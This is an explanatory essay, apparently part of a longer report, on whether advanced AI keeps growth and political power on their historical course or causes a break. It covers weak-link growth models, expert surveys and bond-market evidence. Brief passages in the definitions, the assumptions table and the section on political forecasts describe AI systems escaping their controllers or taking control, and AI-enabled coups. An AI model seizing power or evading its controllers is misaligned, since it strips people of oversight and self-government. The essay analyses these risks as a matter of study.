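# Will advanced AI leave economic and political power where it is, or shift it sharply?

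## What counts as business as usual, and what counts as a break in power?

Machines have been taking over human work for more than two centuries, and economists have mostly studied the effects on output, jobs and wages. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may extend this much further, to most mental work and, through robots, to much manual work. That also raises the question of whether the people and institutions that make binding decisions today would still make them afterwards.

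In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) describes two possible futures. In the one he calls "business as usual", AI is the latest in a series of inventions that includes electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet. Those inventions transformed daily life, yet average US income per person kept growing at about 2% a year for 150 years. One explanation is that new ideas get harder to find, so growth would have slowed without the next great invention. AI might keep growth from slowing for a few more decades. Its effects might also be gradual, since electricity and computers took about 50 years to change the economy.

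In the other future, the growth rate itself rises. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, write most software within the next decade. They help design better algorithms and chips, which make better agents, until firms can run billions of virtual research assistants. Those assistants help invent better robots, which take over physical work. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives provisional estimates for both futures. If automation continues as it has across US private business since 1950, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth accelerates until income in the model becomes infinite around 2060, which could not happen in a real economy. Even then, growth accelerates more slowly than in some forecasts because of weak links, essential tasks that limit total output however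 well the other tasks are done.

Jones falls between the two camps. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) admitted that a career spent studying the 2% line biases him towards the slower future, but said he finds the case for profound change over 25 years persuasive. In *AI links, 8/21/2026*, the economist Arnold Kling (2026) regards the argument of the 2026 essay as fairly standard within the profession.

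Jones's contrast is about growth, but growth alone does not decide who holds power. Here, "business as usual" means more broadly that growth, property and the distribution of power all keep following their historical patterns as AI advances. A break in power is a large and lasting change in who can make and enforce decisions for a state or for the world. An ordinary election does not qualify, because voters can reverse the result at the next one, and neither does a coup that collapses within a week. A permanent seizure of a government by a few people would qualify, as would one state ruling all the others or AI systems ruling everyone.

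This debate often conflates how fast the economy grows, who receives the income, and who can enforce decisions. Economists already distinguish growth from the division of income. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, ask how AI will affect growth and, separately, how it will divide income between labour and capital. Control gets less attention. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the institute of the AI company Anthropic, trace AI's effects to 2030 on output, the labour share, wages, unemployment and movement between jobs, but not on who governs. Models of this kind usually take government as given. In the model Jones and Tonetti use, for example, firms hire workers and rent machines at market prices, which assumes that somebody enforces contracts and ownership.

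### Growth rates and doubling times

Economists usually measure growth as the yearly percentage rise in gross domestic product (GDP) or in GDP per person. GDP is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Because each year's rise builds on the last, small differences in the growth rate become large differences in income over a lifetime. Dividing 70 by the growth rate gives a rough doubling time. At 2% a year, income doubles in 35 years, so a person who lives to 70 sees it quadruple. At 30%, it doubles in about two years and eight months.

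Explosive growth means growth about ten times faster than today's, and writers often set the threshold at 30% a year or more. No long historical record shows growth near that rate. British income per head grew by 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870, which includes the Industrial Revolution (Broadberry 2022, *British economic growth and development*). At that rate, income per head doubles in about 145 years.

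The fast forecasts also differ widely from one another. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor's blog post responding to Jones, puts growth at 30% or more by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because Bayesian Investor expects automation to arrive sooner. An economy growing at 13% a year doubles in a little under six years, which would be extraordinary by past standards but still well short of the usual threshold for explosive growth.

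A rise in the level of income is easy to mistake for a lasting rise in its growth rate. Suppose AI makes a country 20% richer than it would otherwise have been, with the gain spread evenly over 20 years. Annual growth rises by a little under one percentage point for those two decades and then returns to its earlier rate, though people remain richer than they would have been without AI.

This makes the early data hard to interpret. The 2% line is an average, and the record behind it includes the collapse of the Great Depression and the rebound in the Second World War (Conversable Economist, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least*, 2026, a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay). Syverson's *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026) puts US productivity growth at about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, faster than in the 2010s. The speed-up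 began while investment in AI was still small relative to the economy, so Syverson doubts that AI alone started it. Growth of 2.2% is compatible with either another half-century of business as usual or the first years of something much faster.

### Labour, capital and how one replaces the other

The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to people for their work. The capital share is the fraction that goes to the owners of machines, buildings, software and other assets. For example, a bakery might earn 100 a day after paying for flour and power. If 60 goes to the bakers and 40 to the owner of the shop and ovens, the labour share is 60%. If better ovens then double earnings to 200 and the bakers' pay rises to 80, the bakers earn a third more but their share falls to 40%.

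The split matters because, as Jones notes, labour is the main asset that many people trade for what they consume. Someone who owns shares can lose a salary and still have an income, while someone with only work to sell depends on wages or transfers. Jones expects a world in which AI replaces most jobs to be very rich, with plenty to share, but he calls the sharing "a political economy question, not an economics question".

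How far machines can raise capital's share of income depends partly on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input to production can replace another. If a taxi firm has only one driver, a second car adds almost nothing because nobody can drive it, so the elasticity between cars and drivers is close to zero. But a computer that drives as well as a person is a very good substitute for a driver, and the firm will use whichever costs less.

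The elasticity of substitution measures how firms respond to changes in relative prices. Suppose machines become 10% cheaper relative to workers. With an elasticity of 0.5, firms raise their ratio of machines to workers by only about 5%, so they spend less on machines relative to wages and the capital share falls. With an elasticity of 2, the ratio rises by about 20%, spending on machines grows relative to wages, and the capital share rises. With an elasticity of exactly 1, the shares don't change. Below 1, having plenty of one input can't make up for a shortage of the other, and income tends to go to whichever remains scarce. For example, Jones said in his 2025 talk that the share of US GDP paid to computers had fallen from about 3% to 2% over 25 years, even though they had spread everywhere, because their price dropped faster than their use grew.

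Jones and Tonetti cite a 2025 estimate that puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at around 0.4 to 0.5. In their own framework, this elasticity changes as firms hand more tasks to machines. Machines and people are perfect substitutes within any single task, while the tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Full automation is the extreme case, in which machines can do every task that production requires at lower cost than people. Human work would then no longer have to be the scarce input in any task.

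### Force, property and obedience

Control is the ability to enforce a decision when others object. If a tenant refuses a court's eviction order, officers arrive, and if the tenant fights them, more officers follow. The court relies on the state's monopoly on force. Only the state, or someone acting with its permission, may lawfully use violence within its territory, and the state is strong enough to enforce that rule most of the time. The German sociologist Max Weber defined the state by this monopoly.

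Property depends on the same arrangement. The owner of a house, a data centre or a block of shares holds a claim that has value because the state will act against people who ignore it. The claim doesn't require physical possession, so a shareholder in a chip factory may live on another continent and never see the building. People disagree about whether states would keep enforcing such claims if AI became very capable.

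A controller is a person, company or government that can direct powerful AI systems. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals its controllers intend. Alignment in this sense does not imply that the goals are good, so a system that faithfully helps a dictator find dissidents is well aligned with the dictator. The controllers of a poorly aligned system may lose command of it. Jones quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on this risk: "How do we retain power over entities more powerful than us, forever?"

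### When growth and power came apart

China's economic growth sped up while the same party stayed in power. Its economy has grown by more than 9% a year on average since 1978, according to the World Bank, a pace that doubles output about every eight years, and almost 800 million people have left extreme poverty. The World Economic Forum (2015) reports research that dates the start of this growth to a December 1978 meeting of the ruling Communist Party's Central Committee, whose reforms let farmers sell produce in local markets and began the move away from collective farming. But several decades of fast growth also made China far more powerful relative to other states, so a growth gap between countries can shift power between them even when each government stays in place.

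The Norman Conquest of England was a break in power. After 1066, William of Normandy gave the country's land to his followers. By 1086, when his officials surveyed who held what, only about 5% of the land south of the river Tees remained in English hands. After 1075, Normans held every earldom. The new rulers kept much of the old system of government, including the shires, the sheriffs and the treasury, but replaced the people who ran it. The English landowners had valid titles under English law, but these no longer protected them once the state that enforced them had fallen.

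The economy changed far less. Broadberry estimates that British income per head grew 0.13% a year between 1086 and 1700, a rate at which it would take more than 500 years to double. His series starts two decades after the invasion, so it misses the immediate effect of the conquest and its devastation on output, but it does show that replacing almost the whole ruling class did not lastingly speed up growth. Neither country had a technology that could replace both workers and soldiers, so both cases are limited evidence about the odds with AI.

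### The assumptions in dispute

Much of the disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the same forecast of AI progress. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts differ mainly over what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less over how quickly AI is improving. The dispute over power rests on six assumptions. One is that leads compound, meaning that a controller who is ahead in AI can use that AI to get further ahead. If this continued long enough, the controller could gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals combined.

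| Assumption | Answer behind business as usual | Answer behind a break in power | Bears mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| How complete does automation become? | People keep some essential tasks | Machines can do every task, or every task that rulers depend on | Growth, income, control |
| How fast does it come? | Over decades, as with electricity | Within years, before institutions adapt | Growth, control |
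| Does anyone enforce property? | States go on protecting existing claims | Whoever commands force can cancel or ignore them | Income, control |
| Do rulers still need people? | Yes, as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers | No, AI does that work | Control |
| Do leads compound? | No, rivals copy and catch up | Yes, possibly up to a decisive advantage | Control |
| Does AI obey its controllers? | Yes, and many controllers hold it | Yes, but only a few hold it; or no, and AI systems take control | Control |

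Obedience appears on both sides of the table. Well-aligned AI systems that do what they are told will not seize power for themselves, but they could help a small group that wants to.

Few people expect business as usual on every question, or a break on every question. Jones takes very extensive automation seriously and still thinks there ought to be a way to share the gains, which assumes that governments will be able and willing to arrange it. Someone could also consistently expect slow growth and fear an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group illegitimately seizes a state by relying on AI for work that once needed many people. The plotters would need machines that could replace soldiers and officials, but not ones that could also build houses, nurse the sick or run restaurants, so a country could lose its government this way while its growth rate stayed near 2%.

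## What do economists, forecasters and markets expect?

Economists who study growth and technology mostly expect AI to improve a great deal by 2030 but the US economy to keep growing at close to its recent rate. This finding comes from a survey that Karger and colleagues ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts (people who work at AI companies or on AI policy), 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. Respondents were paid, spent an average of eight hours on the survey, and explained their forecasts in writing.

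The expert sample is small and partly self-selected. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts and ended up with 121. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than the full list of invitees, and only two of the 69 came from the pool of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates. Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists' answers by experience and continent and report that this made little difference.

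### Three versions of 2030

Each respondent estimated the odds of three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all programming jobs that take a person five days, and robo-taxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, shortens years of research to months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI could match people's present cost and reliability.

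On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6% and the public gave it 18.1%. Respondents then forecast the US economy with all their uncertainty about AI included ("overall" in the table) and under each scenario. The table gives the median forecasts for 2050.

| US measure | Recent value | Economists, overall | Economists, rapid | AI experts, rapid |
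|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% (2021–2025) | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Adults working or seeking work | 62.6% (January 2025) | 58.3% | 55% | 54% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% (2023) | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Labour share | 55.5% (2025) | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Median household income | $80,610 (2023) | $93,175 | $100,000 | $95,000 |

In the economists' rapid scenario, the economy in 2050 would be 25% larger than in their overall forecast. The country would be very different, but the typical household would still get richer, and the changes in wealth and work both have precedents. Karger and colleagues point out that the richest tenth of Americans last held 80% of the wealth in 1939, and that fewer than 60% of adults were in the labour force in the 1960s, before most women took paid work.

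Part of the fall in participation comes from an ageing population. To isolate AI's effect, Karger and colleagues compared the economists' forecasts for 2050 under slow and rapid AI progress. These differ by about four percentage points, or roughly 10 million jobs.

Economists were very uncertain about these forecasts. They gave an 80% interval, the range in which they expected the result to fall four times out of five. For growth in 2050 under rapid progress, the median interval ran from 1% to 7%. The economy would double in about 70 years at the low end and about ten at the high end. For participation, the interval ran from 45.5% to 61%, and the lower end would mean tens of millions of people had left the workforce.

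### Why such capable machines would add so little growth

The economists' most common reason was that AI would take time to affect the economy, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. Many also expected AI's gains to be uneven, with the need for human work still holding back some sectors. Others pointed out that power plants, chip factories and data centres take years to build. Some expected ageing, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change to cancel part of the gain. Several doubted that any developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, which none has done.

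Delay justifies low forecasts for 2030 better than for 2050, when firms would have had 20 years to adapt to machines that surpass people at most tasks. The survey's design may also have lowered the forecasts. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have relied too heavily on past data, which the survey displayed prominently.

Respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 expected breakthroughs in science and technology to outweigh the obstacles. Some doubted that US GDP would still be a meaningful measure after so much change. Karger and colleagues report that others thought the United States might no longer exist.

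That remark is a rare mention of political order in the findings. The rapid scenario describes what AI can do in 2030, but not who controls the systems, whether they obey, or whether armies and police forces rely on them. It also stops at 2030, so respondents had to imagine the next 20 years of AI progress. The main outcomes are growth, jobs, income and wealth, and most of them presuppose a working American state. A respondent who expected a coup in 2040 could at most have reflected it in a lower growth forecast.

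### Forecasts of much faster change

Other forecasters expect far more. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses Davidson's (2021) definition of transformative AI as AI that remains under human control and pushes world growth above 30% a year. It reports that a later model of Davidson's put the median date for transformative AI at 2043. In 2020, Cotra compared trends in computing power with estimates of the human brain's computation and put the median at 2050, then moved it to 2040 two years later.

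According to Karger and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu (2024) give explosive growth roughly even odds by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour. Korinek (2024) models an economy in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse unless governments redistribute income. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that AI could raise US unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Economists in the survey expected 6% unemployment in 2030, even if AI advanced rapidly.

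Many other forecasts give a date for some level of AI ability but don't predict economic growth. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median forecast on the site Metaculus for the first "general AI system" moved from 2062 to 2032 between 2020 and April 2026. To count, a single system must pass a demanding conversation test, handle a range of robotic tasks and do well on knowledge tests. Someone could accept the 2032 date and still expect economic growth of 3%.

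### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

Two people can disagree about growth because they disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is, or about how much growth it would bring. In the first case, they might both expect 2% growth if progress is slow and 6% if it is rapid, but give different odds to rapid progress. In the second, they might agree on the odds, but one expects rapid progress to bring 3% growth and the other expects 9%.

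O'Neill and colleagues think the gap between published forecasts comes mostly from different beliefs about AI. They compared five scenarios for world income per person up to 2050, ranging from modest gains to an explosion in growth or human extinction. They argue that AI researchers tend to expect human-level AI, while most economists do not. Cunningham (2025) had also concluded that the disagreement is about AI rather than economics.

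Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the variation in the economists' forecasts. For growth in 2030, about 84% of the variation came from individual economists' own uncertainty. Another 16.1% came from economists expecting different growth under the same AI scenario, and only 0.3% came from disagreement about the scenarios themselves. By this measure, the economists' disagreement over AI's economic effects was about fifty times as large as their disagreement over AI progress.

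That ratio probably exaggerates the difference. Economists gave full ranges only for their overall forecast and for the rapid scenario, so the calculation merges slow and moderate progress. If one economist thinks slow progress is far more likely than moderate and another thinks the opposite, the calculation treats their disagreement about AI as a disagreement about economics. The rapid scenario also combines programming, science and robotics, and people who chose it may have pictured different machines. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this second problem but think its effect is small, because respondents described fairly similar machines in their written answers.

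AI experts and economists gave nearly the same combined odds to moderate or rapid AI progress, 62% and 61%. But under rapid progress, AI experts expected growth of 5.3% in 2050, while economists expected 3.5%. Most of the gap between the two groups therefore comes from different beliefs about AI's economic effects. No group's median came near 30% growth. A forecast that high would require AI well beyond the rapid scenario, perhaps full automation, or economic assumptions that few respondents shared.

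### Forecasts of political outcomes

Some surveys of AI researchers cover loss of control. Chow and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent saw a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". O'Neill and colleagues report that 38% of respondents to the 2023 survey gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

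The wording of the 2022 question limits its use here. It groups human extinction with a future in which people survive under AI rule. It also leaves out a sharp shift in power in which some people come to rule the rest, since a dictator with loyal machines would disempower most people but not the whole species.

Karger and colleagues asked for odds on a few ordinary political decisions. Economists gave a universal basic income less than a 1% chance of becoming US policy by the end of 2026, and gave a 15% chance to a federal programme that would spend roughly $120 billion a year on speeding up AI. Neither these forecasts nor the researchers' surveys include a probability for an AI-enabled coup or for one state overpowering the others.

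### What interest rates can reveal

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so their trades may reveal beliefs that surveys miss. Chow and colleagues argue that the best place to look for these beliefs is the long-term real interest rate, the return on a safe loan after inflation. People have little reason to save today if they expect to be much richer in 20 years, or expect to die before then. If many people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest. Expecting either an AI boom or a catastrophe should therefore raise real rates.

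A standard formula shows the size of the effect:

r = ρ + γg + δ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With impatience of 1%, a γ of 1 and no extinction risk, 2% growth gives a real rate of 3%, and 30% growth gives 31%. The formula leaves out uncertainty, which makes people save more as a precaution and so lowers the rate.

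Chow and colleagues tested whether real interest rates rise with expected growth, using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and inflation forecasts for 89 countries. They found that higher growth expectations went with higher long-term real rates. In the blog post that preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI is a long way off or markets badly underestimate it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cites real rates of 1.2% over one year and 1.6% over 30 years in May 2023 as evidence that it is a long way off. The one-year figure is weak evidence, because a one-year loan is repaid long before the dates in most of these forecasts.

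Even the 30-year rate doesn't rule out a modest chance of upheaval. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that, within 30 years, a dollar will be worthless to them because everyone is either dead or living in abundance. The price of a bond that pays out in 30 years should then fall by about a tenth, which adds only about a third of a percentage point to its yearly yield. A 50% chance would add more than two points. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't confidently expect such a future, but they are compatible with a probability like the 14% that economists give the rapid scenario.

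Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a further objection, that growth comes in different kinds. If AI creates products that people badly want, such as longer lives, people may save more to buy them. A commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* accepts that this weakens the inference from low rates, but argues that they still count as some evidence because new goods have historically slowed, but not stopped, the fall in the value of extra consumption.

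### How bond markets react to new models

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) looked at changes in yields instead of their level. They tracked US government bond yields around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. To see whether the movements could be due to chance, they repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years.

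Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi split the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters had moved their date for general AI earlier or later, and found that the falls clustered around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier. The results within 15 trading days of a release hold up reasonably well after a correction for testing many bonds at once, but the results for 30 trading days do not.

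The simple formula predicts the opposite if good news about AI means faster growth. At face value, each release on average lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Andrews and Farboodi treat neither reading as settled. AI might also make government bonds safer by improving the government's finances, or send more income to rich households that save a lot.

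The distribution of AI's gains may matter as much as their size. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca, who models an economy in which AI can automate most human labour. In his model, growth jumps from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that this can happen because good news about AI can shift wealth towards owners of risky assets and leave buyers of safe bonds expecting to consume less. Low rates could then accompany very fast growth whose benefits go to a few people.

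In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren finds that yields fall after companies release closed models, which they keep on their own servers, and rise after they release open ones, which anyone can download. That would fit Maresca's model if investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, but the data don't show why investors traded as they did.

Share prices are even harder to interpret. Faster growth raises future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today, and a risk of extinction lowers their value too. Other events also move markets. A Reuters columnist links rising long-term borrowing costs to the AI investment boom, citing a Goldman Sachs estimate of $7.6 trillion in AI spending over five years, but an oil shock was pushing up inflation at the same time. Bond yields are even less useful for judging expectations about political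 power, because an investor who feared that a new ruler would cancel the national debt would demand a higher yield, and so would one who expected a boom.

### What the data show so far

Karger and colleagues also asked economists what the economy would look like in 2030 under each scenario. Their answers show which measures could distinguish slow from rapid AI progress within a few years.

| US measure | Recent value | 2030, slow | 2030, rapid |
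|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% (2021–2025) | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| Adults working or seeking work | 62% (February 2026) | 61.5% | about 59% |
| Labour share | 55.5% (2025) | 55% | 52% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3.4% (2024) | 8% | 24% |
| Electricity used by AI | 1% (2024) | 2.3% | 7.4% |

So far, growth, participation and the labour share are consistent with either outcome. Growth of 2.4% is as ambiguous as the recent productivity figures. Participation was already declining slowly as the population aged. Economists expect the labour share to slip by 2050 even without rapid progress, so a small decline is weak evidence either way. A drop of several percentage points in a few years would be harder to explain without AI.

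Evidence on jobs is also mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to other workers. But Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark that was not strongly linked to whether their employers had adopted generative AI. Davis (2026) found that US employment in highly exposed sectors has lagged since late 2022 but that wages there have not fallen. A weak job market for beginners could be the start of mass replacement, or a local adjustment like those caused by earlier technologies.

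The use of AI at work could show whether progress is slow or rapid sooner than growth figures could. Economists expect three times as many AI-assisted working hours in 2030 under rapid progress as under slow progress. Their growth forecasts for the two cases differ by little more than one percentage point, a gap that an ordinary recession could hide. But heavy use would not settle how much AI raises growth, because people can use AI for a quarter of their working hours and still spend the rest on tasks that it does not speed up.

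## Why might growth stay close to its past rate?

The most detailed economic case for slow growth is the weak-link model of Jones and Tonetti, in which the work that AI does not speed up limits growth. The model owes much to the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Conversable Economist explains that, on this view, growth depends less on how fast AI improves than on what else holds the economy back.

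### How the model works

The model treats the economy's output, Y, as a combination of many tasks. If Y₁ is the amount of the first task, Y₂ the amount of the second, and so on, then:

Y = [a₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + a₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …]^(σ/(σ−1))

Each weight a reflects the importance of a task, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti set σ below 1, normally at 0.3. The formula is easier to follow at 0.5, where it reduces to 1/Y = a₁/Y₁ + a₂/Y₂ + …. Suppose a restaurant's output depends equally on cooking and serving, and that cooking, serving and output all start at 100. Making the kitchen ten times as productive raises output to about 182. Even an infinitely productive kitchen would raise it only to 200, because the waiters are no faster than before.

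In the model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever costs less. Suppose a factory inspector costs $30 an hour and checks 60 parts, or 50 cents a part. A machine that costs $20 an hour and checks 30 parts is more expensive, at 67 cents a part. If engineers improve it to 40 parts an hour, the two cost the same, and with any further improvement the firm switches to the machine, which automates the task. The pace of automation therefore depends on how quickly machines and people improve, whereas it was an assumption in an earlier model by Aghion and colleagues.

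Jones and Tonetti show that switching a task from a person to a machine adds nothing to productivity at first, because the switch happens when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine improves. If a machine that inspects parts improves by 5% a year, the cost of checking a part halves in about 14 years, while a human inspector would have improved very little. The switch also leaves the same number of workers with fewer tasks, so more of them can work on each task that still needs people.

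In Jones and Tonetti's model, the list of tasks never changes. New inventions count as new ways of doing old tasks, so tilling soil by hand, with an ox, or with a satellite-guided tractor is all the same task. Jones and Tonetti considered adding new products that require new tasks, but left this for later work because it made the model much more complicated.

### What free tasks would add

Suppose machines become so good at some tasks that these are free and unlimited. At σ = 0.5, the terms for those tasks drop out of the sum for 1/Y. Each term is proportional to its task's share of output, so if the free tasks made up a share s, 1 − s of the sum remains and output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). For other elasticities, the factor is 1/(1 − s) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ). The table gives the resulting multiple of today's output.

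| Tasks that become free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of output (about the share of software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (half of all pay for work) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use the second row to represent AI taking over all mental work. At σ = 0.3, unlimited free mental work makes the economy only about 19% larger. Spread over 20 years, that would add a little under one percentage point to annual growth.

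The choice of the elasticity σ matters. Jones and Tonetti base theirs on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. Gechert and colleagues reviewed that literature and argue for an average of 0.3, while Oberfield and Raval estimate 0.5 to 0.7. These figures are upper limits for σ, because firms can also respond to prices by changing which tasks they automate. Later versions of the argument may use an even lower σ. Conversable Economist reports that in Jones's published essay, replacing half of all inputs raises GDP by 19%, which implies an elasticity of 0.2, and Bayesian Investor also gives 0.2 as the model's value.

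The calculation also assumes that the people who used to do the free tasks add nothing elsewhere. Under that assumption, output doubles when half the economy becomes free at σ = 0.5. If all the freed workers and machines moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, the inputs to those tasks would double and output would quadruple. A programmer who loses their job can't immediately become an electrician, so the real gain would probably be somewhere between doubling and quadrupling, and would grow as people retrained.

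Weak links also exist within a single job. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. In slides for a May 2026 talk, Jones points out that there are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because they do more than read scans. He argues that Uber drivers are less protected because a self-driving car takes over their whole job.

### What drove growth after 1950

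To measure what automation has contributed, Jones and Tonetti studied total factor productivity, the part of output growth that additional workers and machines do not explain. In US private business it grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. They split this into baseline growth, which includes people getting better at their tasks, and a bonus from machines improving faster than people. The bonus applies only to the part of the economy that machines run, measured by the capital share:

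1.2 ≈ −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6

Baseline growth was about −0.1% a year at most, the capital share averaged 35%, and machines improved at their tasks by at least 3.6 percentage points a year more than people did. These figures imply almost no improvement in people beyond the gains from longer schooling, which the official data already count separately. Jones and Tonetti doubt that a graduate today, without a computer, writes essays much better than a graduate did in 1950.

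They also calculated that if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950 while existing machines kept improving, at least 87% of the productivity growth would not have happened. Machines would have made their own tasks so cheap that almost all income would have gone to human work, where productivity barely rose. On this account, past growth required machines to keep taking over new tasks as well as getting better at old ones.

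All of this depends on how fast firms automated tasks, which no official statistic measures. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks for each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one at roughly ten-year intervals. By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

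A language model's estimate of how far American firms had automated a task in 1957 is weak evidence. In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. In the March draft, they test what happens if the true automation rate was half the estimate. In that case, the machines' lead over people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, baseline growth rises to as much as 1.1%, and automation may explain little of past growth.

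### Two simulated futures

For the simulations, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Each year the economy spends part of its output on finding new ideas, which improve machines quickly and people slowly. Firms then automate more tasks, output rises, and research gets more funding.

In the slow simulation, automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches 2.5% by 2075, and income per person ends up only 13% above its old trend. The March draft puts the 13% gain in 2060, but its growth path fits 2075 better. The simulation has three endings, whose paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years. In one, machines eventually do every task and growth explodes. In another, 3% of tasks always need people, and growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. In the baseline case, the share of human tasks approaches zero but never reaches it.

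In the second simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. The explosion in growth around 2060 does not happen if some essential tasks always need people. This simulation starts with growth of 4.2% in 2020, but the real economy has grown more slowly so far, at 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025. Newer numbers in Jones's May slides raise growth slightly in the first simulation and to 13% by 2040 in the second.

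Even in the slow simulation's baseline case, growth rises over centuries from near 2% towards 19% a year. That figure is sensitive to the assumed rate of automation. Jones and Tonetti use a single number to measure how strongly growth feeds on itself. Growth explodes if the number is above 1 and settles at a steady rate if it is below 1. They get 0.95 for the slow simulation and 2.06 for the fast one. Halving the automation rate in their approximate formula gives about 0.57 and long-run growth of roughly 1.3% a year. Raising the rate from 1.7% to 1.8% pushes the number just past 1, though growth would still accelerate very slowly at first. The model is therefore a much better guide to the next few decades than to the distant future.

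Other economists have estimated AI's effect over the next ten years alone. According to Jones and Tonetti, Acemoglu (2024) expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Aghion and Bunel (2024) questioned some of his data choices and estimated 0.7 points a year. Neither figure would take the economy far from its usual path.

In *Past Automation and Future*, a summary of a seminar that Jones and Tonetti gave in February 2026, Balsinde suggests that the delay may give people time to deal with inequality, politics and the dangers of AI before growth explodes. Jones warns that the dangers may come before then. Someone who wants to do harm needs to break only one link, for example by using AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory, so weak links can bring some of AI's risks forward even as they delay its benefits.

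### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also expect gradual change, but their argument doesn't depend on an elasticity. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they count as normal technologies even though both transformed society. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people and organisations to adopt the products. Invention can be very fast while adoption remains slow.

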